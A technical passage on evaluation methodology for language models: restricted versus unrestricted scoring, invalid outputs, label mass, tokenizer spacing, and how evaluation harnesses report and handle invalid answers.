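Misread letters can also affect models that grade other models. In one grading set-up for MMLU, "A" means that an answer is correct and "B" that it is incorrect, but the prompt also quotes the original lettered options. As the grader, Llama 3 8B gave 44 wrong verdicts on 500 answers when the right option had the same letter as the wrong verdict. When the researchers reordered the options so that the right one was C or D, it gave one wrong verdict. Every reply in the original order was a valid verdict, so the valid-output rate would not have revealed the problem.

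Guo and colleagues propose six checks:

1. Measure the label mass at the position being scored. If the median is below 0.5, most of the probability goes elsewhere on at least half the items.
2. Look at the top token in the whole vocabulary.
3. Let the model continue from that position, and read what it writes.
4. Make sure the labels start with different tokens when they follow the actual prompt. Splitting each label into tokens on its own can give a different result.
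5. Look at the last characters of the prompt as the model receives it, and test whether a space is missing.
6. Try an answer stem, repeat the other checks, and compare the new scores with whatever they are supposed to predict.

The 0.5 in the first check is a warning level and doesn't guarantee that the top token is a label. With five labels, that is certain only when their combined probability is above 0.83. The two tests conflicted in only 13 of 1,024 measurements, where either a label was the top token with the labels' combined probability below 0.5, or no label was the top token with their combined probability above 0.5.

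Most of these results come from one prompt and 64 questions, and the problem depends heavily on the prompt's wording. The researchers had another model write two new prompts for the forecasting task without telling it about the failure. With either prompt, all eight models had an answer letter as the top token on fewer than half the questions, although three models still had a median label mass below 0.5.

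### Choosing between text and probabilities

No scoring method is best for every model. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared five methods on questions about irony, metaphor, humor and other indirect language. The methods included written answers classified by hand, the probabilities of option labels, and the probabilities of full answers. Label probabilities gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, while written answers were slightly better for the fourth, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. With another GPT model, the best method varied by kind of question.

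These are average accuracies, so the methods may disagree on many more questions than the differences in accuracy suggest. Tsvilodub and colleagues warn that researchers who can choose among methods after seeing the results may overstate their findings, and suggest choosing the analysis in advance.

Both papers that compare letter scores with written answers recommend evaluating the text, because that is what users read. This is a strong argument when the aim is to predict how a model will behave in use, but a weaker one when testing whether the model can distinguish the classes, because its probabilities can contain information that is missing from its text.

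*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) gives an extreme example. Qwen3 0.6B was asked whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the other half had been altered so that they didn't. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Restricted scoring gives the same 50%, because every output was a valid label.

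Yet the gap between the logits of "YES" and "NO" tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid, with an AUC of 0.887. The model could partly distinguish the two classes but was so biased towards "YES" that "NO" never had the higher logit. Requiring a larger gap before counting an answer as "YES" raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers chose this cut-off using other types of logical argument, so it wasn't fitted to the ones they tested. Four demonstrations in the prompt had almost the same effect, raising accuracy to 82% while mostly preserving the order of the gaps.

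In the same test, Qwen3 8B scored higher than the 4B model under restricted scoring (94.3% to 92.3%) but lower on written answers (84.8% to 93.2%). The written answers alone would suggest that the larger model is worse at logic. However, 113 of the 8B model's 1,200 written replies (9.4%) contained neither "YES" nor "NO". That share almost exactly matches the gap between its two scores, so the model probably ranked the right word above the wrong one on nearly all of those replies.

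Token probabilities can also fail to reveal a model's knowledge. *Inside-Out* (2025) trained a classifier on models' internal activity to score candidate answers to factual questions. On 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the correct answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model never wrote that answer in 1,000 attempts.

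## How evaluators handle and report invalid outputs

Many published scores come from a few shared evaluation programs. Unless a researcher changes the programs' default settings, they determine whether an answer outside the label set counts as wrong, is left out of the results, or can't occur at all.

### What the common programs report

The LM Evaluation Harness, a program maintained by the research group EleutherAI, has four ready-made ways to ask a question. EleutherAI's *Prompt Formats* lists them.

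| Format | What the prompt contains | What the program scores |
|---|---|---|
| mcqa | Lettered options, then "Answer:" | The probabilities of the letters |
| cloze | The question without options | The probabilities of the full answers |
| generate | Lettered options and a required closing sentence | The letter in the written reply |
| cot | The question and a request to reason step by step | The final answer in the written reply |

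"mcqa" and "cloze" produce no invalid outputs, because the program only compares the options. With the other two, it has to find an answer in the text. A user can run one task both ways by adding "@mcqa" or "@generate" to its name, but the difference between the two accuracies isn't h, because the prompt changes along with the scoring rule.

EleutherAI's *Scoring & Metrics* lists no built-in metric for the valid-output rate or label mass. When options are compared by probability, the Harness reports accuracy with and without a length correction, and both are restricted accuracies. For written replies, a typical metric is exact match, which gives zero both to a wrong label and to an answer that isn't a label.

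Users can recover some of the missing information by applying a strict and a lenient filter to the same replies. Suppose accuracy is 60% with the strict filter and 75% with the lenient one, and the lenient filter accepts everything the strict one does. Then 15% of the replies were right but badly formatted. The Harness can also save every response, so users can compute the other measures later.

EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (2026) can test models that supply no log-probabilities only on tasks with written replies. For closed chat models, EleutherAI recommends first reading a few sample outputs to check that the program extracts the answers correctly.

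HELM has a similar pair of methods. "Multiple Choice Separate" uses token probabilities, and "Multiple Choice Joint" has the model write the letter of its answer. Mai and Liang's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* uses the joint method for its 2024 leaderboard because many recent model interfaces, including Claude 3's, did not provide token probabilities.

This choice made invalid outputs possible again. Each prompt included five demonstrations, but Claude 3 still replied in complete sentences, so Mai and Liang added the instruction "Answer with only a single letter" for that model. All five Claude models on the leaderboard scored lower than their developer had reported, by 1.4 to 5.0 points. Invalid outputs might explain part of the gap, but so might differences between the prompts. The results table omits the valid-output rate, which would help separate these causes.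 However, HELM publishes every prediction, so a reader could count the invalid ones.

HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, and Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out new features and new leaderboard results.

Guo and colleagues looked for restricted scoring in other evaluation software. AlpacaEval uses models to judge other models' replies, and 12 of its 44 judge configurations compare the probabilities of a fixed list of answers. In OpenCompass, another benchmark suite, 27 of 131 configurations for model judges quote a lettered question and then take the first "A" or "B" in the judge's output as its verdict. Llama 3 8B gave its 44 wrong verdicts under the same kind of prompt.

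A single paper can also use both rules. Abdallah and colleagues scored their open models by letter probabilities, but they seem to have scored GPT-4o and four other models, which they accessed through an interface, by their final answers. If so, any difference in scores between the two groups could come partly from the scoring rule.

### Wrong, excluded, retried or assigned to a class

Suppose a model sorts 100 customer messages, of which 50 are about billing, 30 about delivery and 20 about returns. It gets 73 right. It labels four billing messages "delivery", three delivery messages "billing" and two returns messages "billing". The other 18 outputs are invalid, six for each type of message.

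Suppose a model gives valid outputs for 82 of 100 test items, and 73 of them are correct. Its accuracy is 73% if the evaluator counts invalid outputs as wrong, and 89% (73 out of 82) if the evaluator excludes them. This choice can change which model scores higher. A second model with 95 valid outputs, 78 of them correct, would score higher than the first if invalid outputs count as wrong (78% to 73%), but lower if they are excluded (82% to 89%).

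For F1, counting invalid outputs as wrong isn't a complete rule. The F1 score of one class is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of messages in the class that the model labels correctly, FN is the number it misses, and FP is the number of other messages to which it wrongly gives that label. Macro-F1 is the average over the classes. A wrong label adds one FN to the true class and one FP to the class that the model named. An invalid output adds the FN but names no class, so it costs less than a wrong label. A model could then raise its macro-F1 by writing nonsense whenever it would otherwise be wrong.

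Cook and Song remove this advantage with a round-robin rule. They distribute the invalid outputs as evenly as possible among the incorrect classes, giving priority to the largest class, where an extra false positive lowers F1 the least. In the example, each class receives six. F1 falls from 0.84 to 0.79 for "billing" and from 0.75 to 0.63 for "returns", the smallest class.

| Treatment of the 18 invalid outputs | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
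|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 89% | 0.89 |
| Wrong, with no class assigned | 73% | 0.79 |
| Wrong, with the round-robin rule | 73% | 0.70 |

The rule probably made little difference to Cook and Song's own results, because their models rarely gave invalid outputs.

For another of their measures, Cook and Song exclude failures. They draw ten answers to the same item and use the share that agree as the model's confidence. If two of the ten are unreadable, they divide by eight. If eight failed and the other two agreed, the confidence would be 100%.

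Evaluators can also retry invalid outputs. In the example, this would give an accuracy between 73% and 91%, depending on how many of the 18 new answers were right. Greedy decoding would produce the same invalid output again, so the evaluator has to sample. For the film review, sampling until a label appears returns "positive" 75% of the time, so the item scores 0.75 on average, compared with 0 under unrestricted scoring and 1 under restricted scoring. Retrying can also fail every time, as it did with the invented tool names in the trie experiments.

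When scoring forecasts, evaluators can replace an invalid output with a neutral value. Guo and colleagues recorded a forecast of 0.5 when a written reply contained none of the permitted numbers. This makes sense for a probability, but in a two-class accuracy test it would give half credit to every invalid output.

Sometimes the rule for scoring invalid outputs appears only in the code. An example filter in EleutherAI's *Custom Metrics and Filters* searches a reply for a number and returns an empty string if there isn't one. An exact-match metric would then mark the item wrong, and the final score wouldn't show how many replies lacked a number.

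### One letter, two tokens

A program can also record an invalid output because it checks for the wrong token. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35, while " D", with a leading space, is token 423. If the label set contains only the form that the model doesn't write, unrestricted scoring marks a correct answer invalid. This mismatch can also cause errors in restricted scoring, which may explain the 4.3% accuracy that Sclar and colleagues recorded for one prompt format.

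An evaluator can avoid the mismatch by ending the prompt in "Answer:" and including the space in each label, or by putting the space at the end of the prompt and using bare letters as labels. *Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) compared these conventions on 15 models, using MMLU without demonstrations and restricted scoring for both conventions. The table shows five of the models.

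| Model | Space in the prompt, "A" to "D" | Space in the label, " A" to " D" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.2% | 60.3% |

All 15 models scored higher with the space in the label, and the difference was statistically significant for 13 of them. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 points and averaged about 1 point, enough for Qwen 2.5 72B to replace Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the leader. The largest gain on any dataset was just over 11 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text.

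The models' confidence also matched their accuracy better in 12 of the 15 cases. For Gemma 3 4B, the average gap between the two fell from 7.4 to 1.7 points.

A likely reason is that tokenizers normally join a space to the word after it, so a prompt ending in a separate space token is unusual for the model. The results for Llama 3.1 8B with other prompts fit this explanation. The two conventions gave identical results when the options were numbered, because the tokenizer separates the space from the digit either way. The gain was 1.9 points with five demonstrations, but only 0.5 points and not significant when the model reasoned before answering.

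Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point out that the effect is larger than that of reordering the options. In their tests, however, putting the options before the question had an even larger effect, lowering accuracy by 16 to 17 points.

Their recommendation to include the space in the label isn't right for every prompt. In another test by Guo and colleagues, Qwen3 answered 240 multiple-choice questions, and the correct form of the label was the bare letter, because chat prompts for Qwen3 end in a line break and the reply needs no space before it.

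| Labels compared | Top token is a label | Restricted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| " A" to " D" | 0% | 69.6% |
| "A" to "D" | 98% | 72.1% |

An evaluator who used the spaced letters would report an unrestricted accuracy of zero. With the bare letters, it would be at least 70%, because fewer than 2% of the outputs were invalid. An evaluator who looked only at restricted accuracy could easily miss the mistake, since both sets of letters led to the same choice on 96% of the questions.

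Evaluation programs differ in how they handle the space between prompt and answer. EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference* lists a single space as the default separator, which suits a prompt that ends in "Answer:". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that LightEval, Hugging Face's evaluation program, handles the space differently from one dataset to another.

Adding a space before the labels can also make them indistinguishable. Guo and colleagues tested the prompt from G-Eval, a method in which a model rates summaries from 1 to 5. The prompt ends in a colon with no space after it. Adding a space before each rating raised Qwen3 4B's label mass from 0.00001 to 0.994, but the tokenizer split each label into a space and a digit, so all five ratings had the same first token and the same score.

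When five labels share a first token and a program adds that token's probability once for each label, the reported label mass can approach 5, which is impossible for a probability. Guo and colleagues got a median of 4.985 this way, when the correct value was 0.997.

### When an interface lists only the top tokens

Some interfaces return log-probabilities for only the most probable tokens. If a label isn't on the list, its probability is unknown, but it can't exceed the probability of the last token listed or the total probability of all unlisted tokens.

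Suppose an interface returned only three tokens for the film review: "The" at 0.40, "positive" at 0.24 and "It" at 0.12. "Negative" is missing, so its probability is at most 0.12. The restricted prediction must be "positive", because any listed label outranks any missing one. The label mass is between 0.24 and 0.36, and "positive" accounts for between 67% and 100% of it. The true values are 0.32 and 75%.

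Many calculations need a single number for each label's probability, so evaluators assume a floor value when a label is missing. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, had three models rate answers to questions about images on a scale from 1 to 5. They used the log-probabilities of the five ratings to calculate a range that should contain the human rating 90% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they received log-probabilities for only the top 20 tokens, so they gave any missing rating a probability of 0.00001, or a log-probability of about −11.5.

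This affected fewer than 0.5% of Gemini's ratings. Kumar and colleagues also tried floors of −9 and −15, and neither measurably changed the width of the ranges or how often they contained the human rating.

Kumar and colleagues probably benefited from the position they scored. Their judges wrote an analysis first and then a line such as "Score: 4", and the probabilities were read at the digit, where the top token is almost certain to be a rating. At the first token of a reply, all the labels may be missing. The floor then gives them all the same score, and a program that breaks ties by taking the first label would always choose "A", which would look like a bias in the model.

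A floor can also be too high. Suppose "The" has nearly all the probability, "negative" is listed with a probability of 0.000001, and "positive" is not listed. A floor of 0.00001 would rank "positive" above "negative", even though an unlisted token can't be more probable than a listed one. The floor should therefore never exceed the lowest probability listed.

Even a floor that preserves the order can distort confidence. In the three-token example, it would raise the share for "positive" from 75% to 99.996%. An evaluator should report how many items had missing labels, give the label mass as a range, and repeat any confidence analysis with a different floor.

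### A procedure for reporting

These problems can largely be caught with information that an evaluator already has after one run of an open model.

1. Report unrestricted accuracy, restricted accuracy, the valid-output rate and the label mass for every condition, all from the same prompt and the same logits. Include the spread of the label mass, because an average can hide failures. After Guo and colleagues added an answer stem, Mistral's median was 0.99, but 7 of the 64 items were still below 0.5, and the lowest was 0.002.
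2. List the most common invalid tokens and read what the model writes after them, which may turn out to be a label or a refusal. A label with different spacing or capitals means that the label set is incomplete.
3. Check how the tokenizer splits each label after the actual prompt. The labels need different first tokens, in the form that the model would write.
4. State the guessing baseline that fits the rule. For equally common classes, this is 1/K, or the valid-output rate divided by K if invalid outputs count as wrong. Also count how often each label wins, to detect a model that always gives the same one.
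5. Repeat all of this after any change to the prompt, the demonstrations or the network. A change can affect even the tokenization. In Phi-3, the five forecast numbers shared a first token until Guo and colleagues added the answer stem.

The table applies the procedure to invented results for 1,000 film reviews, half of them positive. The prompt ends in "Sentiment:" and the labels are " positive" and " negative", each with a leading space. Guessing gives 50% restricted accuracy in every row.

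| Condition | Valid outputs | Label mass | Unrestricted accuracy (guessing) | Restricted accuracy | Most common invalid token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 0.93 | 84% (48%) | 86% | " The" |
| Head group 1 removed | 20% | 0.15 | 18% (10%) | 85% | " The" |
| Head group 2 removed | 97% | 0.94 | 50% (49%) | 51% | " The" |
| Both groups removed | 20% | 0.14 | 10% (10%) | 52% | a comma |
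| Labels reversed in the demonstrations | 96% | 0.93 | 12% (48%) | 13% | " The" |
| Space added to the end of the prompt | 0% | 0.00 | 0% (0%) | 71% | "positive" |

Removing head group 1 makes the model much less likely to answer with a label. There is no sign that it has become worse at telling the reviews apart, because a drop from 86% to 85% is within sampling error. With head group 2 removed instead, the model still answers with a label, but its choice is no better than guessing.

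Despite that second result, the model may still have information about the classes. If " positive" wins on nearly every review, a strong preference for that label may be hiding a useful difference in the logits, as it did when Qwen3 0.6B answered "YES" to every logic question. The evaluator could check by measuring how well the gap between the two logits separates the classes.

With both groups removed, unrestricted accuracy is only 8 points lower than with just group 1 removed, but restricted accuracy is 33 points lower. Removing both groups eliminates the model's tendency to produce labels and its ability to rank them.

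Reversing the labels in the demonstrations brings both accuracies far below chance, because the model follows the demonstrations and swaps the label names. It still separates the classes well.

The last row doesn't support any conclusion about the model yet. Its most common invalid token is "positive" without a leading space, which is the correct form of the label when the prompt already ends in a space. The evaluator should add the labels without leading spaces to the label set and score the run again.

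If the model had returned only text, the evaluator would know only the valid-output rate and the unrestricted accuracy. Restricted accuracy could still be bounded between 50% and 53% after removing head group 2, and between 12% and 16% with reversed labels. After removing head group 1, the range would be 18% to 98%, too wide to tell whether the model's ranking of the labels was intact or worse than guessing.
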